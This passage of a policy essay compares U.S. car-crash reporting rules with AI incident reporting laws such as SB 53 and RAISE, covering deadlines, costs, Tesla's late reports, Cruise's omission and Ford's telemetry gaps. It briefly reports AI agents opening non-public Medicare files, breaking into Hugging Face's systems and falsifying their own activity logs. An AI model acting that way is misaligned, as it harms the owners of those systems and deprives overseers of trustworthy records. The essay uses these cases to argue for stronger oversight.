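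SB 53 addresses this with two deadlines. A developer normally has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This gets urgent information to someone who may be able to use it. But the shorter deadline covers only physical danger, so an agent copying medical records from one hospital after another would not necessarily trigger it, even though each hospital would benefit from a warning that day.

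A one-day rule limited to incidents that the developer has not contained would avoid most of the burden that carmakers complained about. Such incidents should be rare, and a company dealing with one will already have staff working on it. The developer could first phone to report what is happening, which systems are affected and whom to call back, then send a written report later. According to NHTSA, most carmakers already made such calls voluntarily, which suggests that this is feasible.

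The call would be of little use unless somebody could act on it. The first people to tell are usually the owners of the affected systems, who can revoke credentials or disconnect a machine. The receiving agency also needs a duty officer with authority to alert other developers or public bodies. A state that does not plan to staff this post would gain little from a 24-hour deadline. NHTSA gained little from its own for the same reason.

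### What the reports cost

NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year and estimates that they will take companies 19,208 hours in total, compared with 31,319 hours under the previous version of the Order. It allows two hours for each submission, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. At the wages NHTSA assumes, each report costs $252.59, and the
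industry total is about $2.4 million a year.

NHTSA itself expects to spend 15 minutes each on three-quarters of the reports and an average of two hours each on the rest, for a total of 6,582 hours and about $708,000 a year. That covers the initial screening but not any investigation that follows. The agency expects to spend roughly one hour reading reports for every three hours companies spend writing them. If a legislature requires reports without funding this work, many of them will probably go unread.

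The drop of 12,111 hours, or 39 per cent, cannot be attributed to the longer deadline alone, because the 2025 amendment also removed duplicate reports, the ten-day update, the monthly confirmation and some fields on the form, and NHTSA revised its estimates based on experience. The two-hour figure covers only compiling and submitting a report. The filing gives no figure for keeping someone available on a Sunday in case a crash occurs, which was the main burden attributed to the one-day rule.

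The estimates are also inconsistent. Another part of the same filing gives the reduction as 30,220.5 hours, which does not match the two totals. The notice that will appear on the reporting form puts the form's completion time at about 30 minutes, a quarter of the time used in the cost estimate.

NHTSA's figures also leave out the screening work, which is why the Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls them too low. Early information is often ambiguous, so a company may have to keep checking an incident in case a later detail brings it within the Order. If companies spent 15 minutes on each of the roughly 18,000 yearly claims and notices in the Alliance's count, screening would add 4,500 hours, equal to nearly a quarter of NHTSA's total. The 15 minutes is only an assumption, but the omitted work could be significant without making the Order expensive by the car industry's standards.

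NHTSA expects companies to update 9 per cent of first reports on Level 2 crashes and 4 per cent of five-day reports on ADS crashes. The difference is plausible because ADS vehicles usually record more, which makes their first reports more complete. If the rates are right, few five-day reports will be updated, which suggests that five days is long enough for a usable account. This evidence is limited because companies do not have to seek out new information, so some reports will stay uncorrected because nobody checked them.

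For frontier AI, the cost of writing reports is unlikely to be a serious objection. Even if a report on a model incident took a hundred times as long as a crash report, it would cost about $25,000 at NHTSA's rates. Searching the logs for incidents could cost far more, so a drafter who wants to limit the burden should first consider how to reduce that cost.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's audit of Tesla shows that a company can miss a short deadline by months without the agency noticing at the time. When NHTSA opened the audit on August 19, 2025, it said it had identified numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). In most cases, the Order had required Tesla to report within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single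 batch and others on a rolling basis.

Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025) quoted NHTSA as saying the audit aimed to establish the cause and scope of the potential delays and what Tesla had done to address them.

On September 25 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which identified 123 reports by number. NHTSA sent a revised version on October 10 and extended the reply deadline from November 6 to November 21. For each report, the agency asked when Tesla first received notice of the crash and why the report came so much later. It also asked for a chronology of outages since August 2021, including failures in the flow of data from vehicles and in the tools that search Tesla's databases.

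The type of failure matters because the Order's deadline runs from notice, not from the crash. If a faulty component stopped a car from sending its data, Tesla may not have known about the crash, and a report filed six months later could still have been on time. NHTSA had preliminary information that communication faults in some vehicles may have played a part. But if the data reached Tesla's servers and a broken search missed it, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had already received notice. The Order's definition of notice does not specify whether a company receives data when a server stores it or when an employee reads it.

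At least some of the reports may fall into this gap. The October letter says Tesla had recognized that certain data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and had started searching "older data" for reportable ones. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished and, for reports Tesla attributed to an "Internal Data Process Review", when the first employee was notified of the crash.

Tesla may also have failed to report some crashes at all. In September NHTSA said it had received allegations of unreported crashes that customers had brought to Tesla's attention, and asked for a list of any such cases. The October letter replaced that request with questions about how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data does not corroborate. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to a news article, killed four people. A deadline does little about such omissions.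 Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) had already criticized that year's amendment for failing to address underreporting meaningfully.

Tesla sent an initial response on November 21. In the accompanying letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity" because they reveal how its vehicles transmit data and how it finds and investigates incidents. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check Tesla's explanation. The audit was still open in late April 2026, eight months after it began, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

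An open audit does not establish that Tesla broke the rules, and a technical fault could plausibly explain a batch of late reports. Whatever the cause, NHTSA could see the delay only after Tesla filed the reports. Until then, the agency could not tell an unreported crash from no crash unless it learned of the crash from another source.

The monthly confirmation that NHTSA abolished in 2025 addressed part of this problem by making companies state that they had nothing new to report. The form probably added little for carmakers that file every month anyway. It would be more useful for frontier AI, where reports should be rare and a state could receive none for a year. A quarterly statement that the developer has reviewed its logs and found no reportable incident would take little work beyond the review itself. It would give officials a specific claim to check and make it harder for a company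 to say later that nobody had looked.

### What missing a deadline can cost

Under the Order, a late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per day of violation, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the case to the Department of Justice, which can sue to compel a response. The 2025 amendment did not cancel earlier violations, so a company can still face penalties if it missed the one-day deadline while it was in effect.

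A single report would have to be almost 14 years late to reach the maximum fine, which equals about 5,000 days at the full daily rate. If all 123 Tesla reports proved to be violations in one related series, the total would reach the maximum once they were late by an average of 41 days, and further delay would not increase the possible fine.

Actual penalties may be much lower than the maximum. In 2024 Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million over reports that did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The sum was about 1 per cent of today's maximum, though the case did not concern a missed deadline.

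The AI laws differ from the Order, and from one another, in how long a developer has to report, what event starts that period, and how large the penalty for a violation can be.

| Regime | Deadline for first report | What starts the clock | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Order, since June 2025 | 5 calendar days; lower-tier ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month | Receiving notice, verified or not | $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series |
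| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering the incident, or discovering that it poses that risk | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones |
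| RAISE, as the governor's office described it on signing | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved, or reasonably suspecting it | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |

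Anyone reading Illinois's SB 315 should look for the same three details, and pay particular attention to the verb that starts the clock.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but California's Act does not fine them if they fail to. A well-funded start-up could train a powerful model long before its revenue made it a "large" developer. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case against a large developer. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The European fine rises with turnover, so it should remain a deterrent for the largest developers.

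The Order's daily penalty also gives a company a reason to file after it has missed the deadline, because each further day can add to the fine. At the maximum rate, the fine for one late crash report exceeds the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 after 36 days. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court could consider a long delay, but the law sets no daily penalty. Because the maximum is fixed, a developer that has already missed the deadline and doubts that anyone will find out has little incentive to report.

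### The Medicare files on three clocks

A recent disclosure shows how much a reporting deadline depends on when it starts. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the event. The following hypothetical comparison assumes that each rule covered the event, although opening files would probably not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, and New York's law does not take effect until 2027.

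Because the exact date in August matters, the second row gives the results for the whole month.

| Clock starts at | 72-hour deadline | 5-day deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence, June 18 | 81 days late | 79 days late | 69 days late |
| Notice, between August 1 and 31 | 7 to 37 days late | 5 to 35 days late | 25 days late to 5 days early |
| Confirmed discovery | On time if confirmed on or after September 7 | On time if confirmed on or after September 5 | On time if confirmed on or after August 26 |

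If the deadlines run from the event itself, OpenAI misses all three by more than two months. If they run from when OpenAI learned of the event, it misses the two shorter deadlines regardless of which day in August that was, and meets the 15-day deadline only if it learned on August 26 or later. If they run from when OpenAI confirmed what happened, it could meet all three by completing its inquiry in the second week of September. At the Order's maximum daily rate, the possible fine for missing a five-day deadline would be about $2.2 million if the deadline ran from the event, between $139,000 and $976,000 if it ran from when OpenAI learned of it, and nothing if it ran from confirmation and that came late enough.

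A deadline that runs from when an incident occurs gives the clearest result, but it would penalize a company for failing to report something it did not know about. This might encourage closer monitoring, though it might also discourage companies from reporting incidents they discover after the deadline.

A clock that starts on confirmation has the opposite weakness, since the company controls when its inquiry ends. Under the version of New York's bill passed in June 2025, facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred were enough to start the 72 hours. If the governor's office described it accurately, the signed version starts the clock on "determining" that an incident occurred, which suggests a conclusion that a company could take weeks to reach. California's "discovering" is ambiguous. It could mean learning that an agent entered a system, or concluding that this met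 the legal definition of a critical safety incident. The second reading is especially lenient where the definition depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk, because the clock would not start until the company had concluded that the incident met it.

Companies have a fair reason to want to confirm an incident before reporting it, since early accounts are often wrong. NHTSA accepts unverified allegations anyway, because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh and verification would delay them. It publishes crash reports every month, so a mistaken allegation against a carmaker can become public. Cal OES keeps individual reports confidential, so an AI developer in California could file early and correct the report later with less damage to its reputation.

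Notice is therefore probably the best starting point, but the Tesla audit shows that the word needs a tighter definition. If OpenAI's systems recorded the agent's actions on June 18, the company arguably had notice that day, and the deadline would run from the same date as one based on occurrence. But if notice requires a person to read the log, a company can delay the deadline by not looking. A drafter could settle this by starting the clock when an employee, a contractor or an automated alert identifies a possible incident. A separate rule could require developers to check their logs for listed events at fixed intervals. With a 30-day interval and a five-day deadline, the Medicare report would have been due by July 23, provided the event was on the list and the check detected it.

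The form should also have fields for both the date of the incident and the date the developer discovered it. Of these, SB 53 requires only the incident date. From a report's required contents, Cal OES could calculate that it arrived 84 days after the incident, but could not tell whether the developer had met the deadline of 15 days from discovery.

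## Getting facts that only the developer holds

### Two crashes Ford did not know about

A carmaker can comply fully with the Order while knowing little about how its cars crash. The Order requires a company to report a crash once it has notice of one, but not to build cars that would give it notice. No federal rule requires a carmaker to record whether a Level 2 system was on during a crash, or to have the car send that information back.

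The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, documented this gap in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It examined two crashes from 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 miles per hour. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The crash in San Antonio on February 24 killed one person, and the one in Philadelphia on March 3 killed two. The NTSB mainly blamed the Ford drivers' inattention, but for the San Antonio crash it also listed the automation's failure to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor.

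Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company for details. According to the NTSB, Ford then informed NHTSA, as the Order required. The Order's one-day deadline for fatal crashes was still in force, but it did not prevent these delays because it ran only from when Ford learned of a crash.

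The cars could send data to Ford if their owners consented. One telemetry programme transmitted information about BlueCruise, but Ford had not designed it to detect crashes, and its data did not show whether an air bag had inflated. The transmitted data stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and covered none of the Philadelphia trip.

The cars also had a feature that calls emergency operators after a crash, using the driver's phone. It made no call in San Antonio, probably because the driver had never switched it on. It did call in Philadelphia, and the NTSB's account implies that Ford also received some crash data. But that data did not show whether BlueCruise was in use. So one Ford system could detect a crash and another could detect that BlueCruise was in use, but neither was set up to connect the two.

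The recordings inside the cars were also incomplete. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved nothing from the crash, and investigators could not establish why. The one in Philadelphia saved only the last two seconds before impact. Investigators needed Ford's help to read this data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring module. The NTSB says that without that help, neither its staff nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

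Police reports are therefore a weak check on whether carmakers report every Level 2 crash. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver did tell police that her car was in "auto drive" mode, but Ford didn't hear about the crash until the NTSB contacted the company.

### The company that monitors best reports most

Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. In 16 of them, Ford heard about the crash from the driver or the driver's representative. Only two listed telemetry as the source. One involved a test of a system still in development, and in the other, according to its description, the driver reported the crash. None of the 35 reports clearly began with a signal from a customer's car, though the source is unknown for 11.

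Tesla filed 2,439 reports over the same period, about 85 per cent of all Level 2 reports. Telemetry was listed as the source in 83 per cent of them. The next two carmakers filed 99 and 60, and 17 others filed 31 or fewer each. Level 2 systems are also common in other carmakers' vehicles. In a study of nine large carmakers that did not include Tesla, 54 per cent of model year 2023 vehicles had lane centring, which together with adaptive cruise control makes a Level 2 system. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's files probably do not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

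The gap between Tesla and the others does not prove this on its own. Tesla owners may use their system more often, or the system may crash more. Telemetry also cannot explain the whole gap, because the 17 per cent of Tesla's reports that did not list it still come to about 400, four times the next company's total. The two Ford crashes are better evidence, since they show how a company can fail to notice a fatal crash that it was willing to report.

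NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. This gives carmakers an incentive not to add crash signals to their telemetry. A carmaker that adds one will have more reports to write and will look more dangerous in the public files. It will also have more deadlines it could miss, as the audit of Tesla's late reports illustrates. A carmaker that leaves the signal out avoids all this without breaking any rule. Nothing in the NTSB's report suggests that Ford had this motive, but a reporting regime should not depend on companies ignoring this incentive.

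### A duty to look

In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) called the Order's reliance on notice a significant weakness. It argued that manufacturers may claim they have nothing to report because they do not collect telemetry, even though many use vehicle data for their own development. It proposed that any manufacturer with "the technical capability to receive data" or to monitor its vehicles' performance should have a duty to identify and report incidents.

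NHTSA kept the definition, replying in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that notice already includes information from any source and in any form, not only telemetry. This answers a company that claims a customer's phone call does not count, but it does not help when a company receives no information at all. The forum post about the San Antonio crash counted as notice, and Ford reported the crash, but only after someone happened to write the post.

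The Consumer Reports proposal has its own weakness, because "technical capability" could mean several things. Ford's cars had a data connection, and the NTSB says that Ford's telemetry programmes were capable of sending the relevant information, so Ford would probably have had a duty to reprogram them. A carmaker whose vehicles had no connection would have no such duty. In principle, this would reward companies for removing the connection, though few would do so because they use it to sell services and update software.

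The NTSB's recommendation avoids this problem by making the capability compulsory. In letters from April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require that new vehicles with Level 2 systems notify the manufacturer of any crash that meets the Order's criteria. It also asked for a rule on what these cars must record, including whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults. Both recommendations apply only to new vehicles, so they would not change the millions already on the road. The Consumer Reports proposal could cover older cars that already have a connection, so the two approaches are more useful together than either is alone.

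The NTSB recommended a recording rule in 2017, after investigating a fatal 2016 crash in Florida. The Department of Transportation placed a related proposal on its agenda in 2024, but NHTSA dropped it in 2025. The European Union has required new car models since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024, to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems around the time of a crash. The NTSB notes that this would in effect capture Level 2 use as well. The EU requirement makes it hard to argue that such recording is impractical.

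NHTSA reasonably says that design standards for hardware and software fall outside the scope of an incident reporting framework, so a requirement to record data would need a separate rule. But NHTSA abandoned its work on that rule, and until that work resumes, companies will keep reporting under the Order only what they happen to notice.

### What Cruise left out

Better telemetry does not help if a company knows the facts and omits them. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect her underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

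More than 100 Cruise employees had been told of the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, October 3, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, later commissioned the investigation, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with California's Public Utilities Commission.

NHTSA learned of the dragging late and indirectly. Cruise employees described the crash to the agency in a video call that morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical difficulties kept the relevant part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise filed its one-day report that afternoon. The report was supposed to include pre-crash, crash and post-crash details, but its narrative ended with the car's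 first stop. The ten-day report, filed on October 11, also omitted the dragging. Cruise did not describe it in a report until November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024.

NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise. Cruise had sent a full copy on October 3, before it filed the first report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on October 24, ten days before Cruise corrected its federal report.

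Cruise's reason for leaving out the dragging is less clear. Quinn Emanuel reported that Cruise had intended to let the video "speak for itself", and that its leaders were preoccupied with correcting press stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the law firm found no intention to mislead regulators, and said that some employees who knew of the dragging had not told the colleagues who had to explain the crash. Sending the video fits this explanation, but the firm was working for both Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length in its report but did not cover General Motors' own.

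Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. That is hard to reconcile with a finding of honest confusion, although the admission was part of a negotiated settlement. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. The company had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. A settlement with the Public Utilities Commission added $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three sums total about $2.1 million, and losing the permit probably cost the company far more.

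NHTSA also used the consent order to obtain information that the Order does not require. For at least two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on the miles its vehicles had travelled, changes to its driving software, and known traffic violations. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four others, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, that needed more detail about what the automated system had done. NHTSA might never have learned of these gaps if the October crash had not led to the review.

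Cruise reported this crash within a day, so a check on deadlines alone would have found nothing wrong. NHTSA caught the omission because it could compare the company's account with a recording. California's SB 53 requires a short plain description of the incident but no underlying evidence. An AI developer could leave out the most important part of an incident, deliberately or not, and Cal OES would have nothing to compare with the description. A better rule would require the developer to preserve the relevant logs as soon as it identifies a possible incident, and to hand them over on request.

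### What silence means

Now that NHTSA has dropped the monthly confirmation, a carmaker that files no reports may have had no reportable crashes. It may also have had crashes that it never heard about, decided the Order did not cover, or is late in reporting.

Bringing back the old form would settle only some of these doubts. It may deter deliberate omissions, because signing a false statement is riskier for a company than staying silent. But the statement covers only what the company knows, so its value depends on how hard the company has looked. For about a month after the Philadelphia crash, Ford could truthfully have said that it had nothing to report about it.

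A more useful form would have carmakers describe how they looked for crashes, including which sources they searched and what share of their Level 2 vehicles can send a crash signal. Ford would have reported a share close to zero for early 2024, so NHTSA would have known not to infer much from a month without reports. Reporting the share would take little effort, because it would change only when the company sold new models or updated its software. Companies with good telemetry would also get some credit for it, where otherwise their high counts only make them look bad.

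### Where an AI developer's records run out

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers is usually better placed than Ford was. Every request passes through its machines, so it can record what the model received and did, much as a driverless taxi company can monitor its own fleet. Its records can still be incomplete.

One limit is that a company may delete its logs before anyone discovers an incident. Companies have good reasons to delete logs, which take up storage and contain private information. In the Medicare case, at least 44 days passed before OpenAI learned what its agent had done. If it had deleted the agent's logs after 30 days, it might not have been able to establish what happened. Anthropic could find its three intrusions only because it had kept the records of its test runs.

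A hospital or law firm may insist that the developer delete prompts and outputs immediately to protect patients or clients. This resembles Ford's telemetry, which needed the owner's consent, and a drafter should not simply ban such arrangements. But the developer may not need the content. The NTSB wants cars to transmit whether an air bag inflated and whether the automation was on, which reveals little about the driver's life. A developer could similarly scan activity as it happens and store only a record of each safety alarm, with the time and the account. A rule could require the customer to keep the full logs in case investigators need them. However, an alarm detects only what its designers anticipated, and nobody can search deleted text later for anything else.

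When a customer such as a bank uses a developer's model through a cloud provider, the provider may hold the only logs. The Order deals with similar arrangements by naming fleet operators and suppliers as well as carmakers, so whoever learns of a crash is likely to have a duty to report it. SB 53 places its reporting duty only on frontier developers. If a cloud provider sees a model break into someone else's network, it has no duty under that law to tell the state, and the developer may never hear about it. A drafter could extend the duty to large cloud providers, or at least require them to notify the developer.

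Facts about incidents are even harder to get for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware without sending anything back to the developer. In that case the developer, like a carmaker whose vehicles have no data connection, will learn of incidents mainly from victims, researchers or the press. Requiring developers to keep logs would not change this, though large hosts of open-weight models could keep them. Officials should expect few reports about these models and should not take that as a sign of safety. Otherwise, a developer that closely monitors a hosted model would look worse than one that has published its weights and cannot see what people do with them.

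When a model is used internally, by contrast, the developer can log everything its own staff and agents do with it, but outsiders may have no sign that anything went wrong. The main risk is therefore that the developer overlooks what is in its logs or decides not to report it.

These differences suggest that an AI developer with "nothing to report" should confirm that it has reviewed its logs and also estimate how much use of its models those logs cover. It could give separate figures for its own service, customers who have opted out of storage, outside clouds and internal use. For open-weight models, it would usually have to say that it doesn't know. Officials would still learn from that answer where a lack of reports is weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

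### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

In the Hugging Face case, two companies each held part of the facts about a single incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. On August 26, OpenAI published its report, and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published reviews based on access that OpenAI had given them.

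Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the intrusion four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI could eventually trace the attack to its agents, so at least some of the evidence was presumably in its own systems before it recognized what had happened. It is unclear how long OpenAI would have taken to make the connection if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it.

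In the Philadelphia crash, similarly, the police had the wreck and the driver's statement, while Ford could find out what BlueCruise had been doing. An NTSB inquiry linked the police's evidence with Ford's. No public body is clearly responsible for making that kind of link after an AI incident. If a company reports an unexplained intrusion, an agency could send the dates and affected systems to every frontier developer and require each to search its logs. Federal law lets NHTSA demand answers to such questions from carmakers, but SB 53's reporting provisions do not give Cal OES a comparable power.

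Anthropic, by contrast, found the intrusions in its own records before the victims it contacted had noticed anything. Hugging Face is a technology company with engineers who can recognize an attack, but many victims have no such engineers. A reporting regime that relied on victims to come forward would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents. With reports only from developers, regulators would have learned about the Hugging Face incident after the public did.

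AI agents can falsify their own activity records, as METR found in the Hugging Face case, so a developer's logs may be unreliable even when the developer is honest. A car's crash recorder can fail, as one did in San Antonio, but it cannot rewrite its stored data. A recording rule for AI agents should therefore require the developer to keep at least one copy of the logs where the agents cannot change it.

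### Comparing the remedies

Drafters have at least five ways to obtain facts that a developer holds or could hold. The table shows how much each might have helped in the three cases. The entries are estimates because none of the five was fully in place in any case.

| Remedy | Ford's two crashes | Cruise's omission | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | Better evidence, but Ford would have learned no sooner | Little help, since a video existed | More reliable logs for tracing the agents |
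| Duty to monitor | Ford would probably have known within a day | No help, since Cruise knew | OpenAI might have identified its agents before July 20 |
| Reports from victims and the public | A forum post alerted Ford to one crash | Limited, since few outsiders saw the full event | Hugging Face disclosed the breach first |
| Protected staff disclosures | No help, since staff did not know | Possible, since over 100 employees knew | Useful only once staff had made the connection |
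| Outside audit | Could have shown that the telemetry lacked crash signals | A comparison of report and video exposed the omission | Reviewers found conduct that bore on how serious the breach was |

A duty to keep logs does little unless someone reads them, but most of the other remedies depend on it. Auditors need records to examine, and an employee who raises a concern is easier to believe if the records still exist. A retention period of at least 90 days for agents that can act on other people's systems would have covered the delay in the Medicare case. Storing logs for that long puts privacy at risk, and the logs may attract thieves. A drafter can reduce both risks by requiring long retention only for an agent's actions, such as the systems it contacted and the files it opened, and a shorter period for ordinary conversations.

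A duty to monitor would most directly address the notice gap. It would also remove much of the disadvantage of being the only company that looks for incidents, but only if it applied to every comparable developer. The duty would have to define adequate monitoring, or a developer could comply with a search that finds nothing. For cars, the NTSB can name a few signals, such as air bag deployment, that almost always indicate a serious crash. AI developers have no equally reliable signal for most harms. An agent's unauthorized access to an outsider's system may come closest to having one, because the developer can compare the addresses its agents contacted with those it had authorized.

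Reports from the public put little burden on companies and do not depend on the companies' honesty. NHTSA accepts complaints from vehicle owners, and two of Ford's 35 reports came from such complaints. Victims of an AI incident often can't tell whether a model was involved. Cal OES's portal for public reports would therefore be more useful if the agency could ask developers to search their records for a match, as the NTSB's inquiry in effect asked Ford to do.

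Staff disclosures matter most for internal incidents, which may have no outside victim, but the Cruise case is a reason not to expect too much from them. More than 100 people knew of the dragging, yet Cruise filed two incomplete reports, and NHTSA credits the video, not an employee, with revealing the omission. Some employees may have assumed that colleagues had already told the agency, and legal protection from retaliation would not correct that assumption. A company could reduce the risk of omissions by having an engineer who has seen the full record sign each report, so that the people writing it know what their colleagues know.

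Outside auditors can test all the other remedies, but the result depends on who hires them and sets the questions. Quinn Emanuel had broad access at Cruise, reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people. But its client chose the scope, and the review left General Motors' role largely unexamined. METR and Redwood Research likewise depended on access that OpenAI granted after the event. Developers may be less willing to grant access when an incident is not already public.

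NHTSA declined to require independent verification of crash reports, partly because checking each one would delay it. Delay is a fair objection to verifying reports before they are filed, but it doesn't rule out audits afterwards. An auditor chosen or approved by the agency could sample a developer's logs once or twice a year, look for reportable events, and compare them with the developer's reports. For a regime that may receive only a handful of reports a year, such audits might be the only way to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

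## Turning incident counts into rates

### Why the Order's counts cannot rank companies

From July 2021 to December 2024, NHTSA collected 1,692 records of incidents involving Level 4 vehicles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that these records described only 977 separate incidents. Some of the extra records were updates, and others came from a second company that had to report the same crash. General Motors filed its own report on every Cruise crash, while the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers reported only crashes with those drivers on board. Counting records would therefore overstate Cruise's crashes more than Waymo's.

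Duplicates are fairly easy to remove with the number NHTSA uses to link reports of the same crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found only five pairs that this number had not linked among 2,668 incidents. Differences in what companies know are harder to correct for, since a carmaker with good telemetry learns of more of its crashes.

The lack of mileage data matters most when a fleet is growing. Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance. About 50 million of those miles came before 2025, which leaves roughly 120 million for that year, about three times the 2024 figure. If the cars had crashed at a constant rate and the reporting rules had stayed the same, Waymo's reports would have roughly tripled.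 But in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, which would have lowered the count even if the cars drove no differently.

### The requests for mileage

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to turn its early-warning system into a means of comparing technologies. It said that collecting total fleet mileage would change the Order's focus and add to its burdens, but it agreed to consider presenting the data in ways that would help the public review it.

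Two commenters asked for mileage. The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) wanted monthly miles and operating hours for each state or locality, with separate figures for driving with the automation on and off. It pointed out that a technology with ten reported crashes may be safer than one with two. It limited its request to commercial ADS operators, which already track their fleets' mileage, because carmakers may know little about how customers use privately owned cars. IIHS (2026) asked for each fleet's monthly mileage by location and a database with one record per crash.

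Other commenters had different priorities. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that data were of limited use without vehicle numbers or mileage, but it did not ask NHTSA to collect either. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle licensing in the United States and Canada, wanted more reports of minor crashes because they can reveal patterns. The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) wanted NHTSA to prioritize incidents that disrupt traffic, public transport or emergency services.

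NHTSA's point about the burden of reporting mileage is reasonable for Level 2 systems, but weaker for driverless fleets. In its reply, NHTSA treated mileage as a single proposal and did not separately weigh Virginia's narrower version. Virginia and IIHS also both argued that mileage would help NHTSA find defects, which is the purpose of the Order. Suppose that a fleet's collisions with parked cars rise from 10 a month to 20 after a software update. The update may have changed nothing if the fleet also drove twice as far, but it deserves attention if the fleet drove the same distance. NHTSA could open an investigation to find out, but that takes much more work than reading a monthly figure.

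### What lies between incidents and reports

Mileage alone would not make the counts comparable, because companies also miss some incidents and may not report all the ones they find. The expected number of reports is the product of four quantities:

expected reports = exposure × true incident rate × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

The following table applies this to two AI developers, using invented numbers.

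| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 50 million | 5 million |
| True incidents per million sessions | 2 | 8 |
| Incidents | 100 | 40 |
| Share detected | 80% | 25% |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 100% | 100% |
| Expected reports | 80 | 10 |
| Reports per million sessions | 1.6 | 2.0 |

A looks eight times worse than B by raw count. Dividing by sessions puts them in the right order but makes B look only 25 per cent worse, although its true rate is four times A's. If B reported only half of what it detected, it would file five reports, or one per million sessions, and would again look safer than A.

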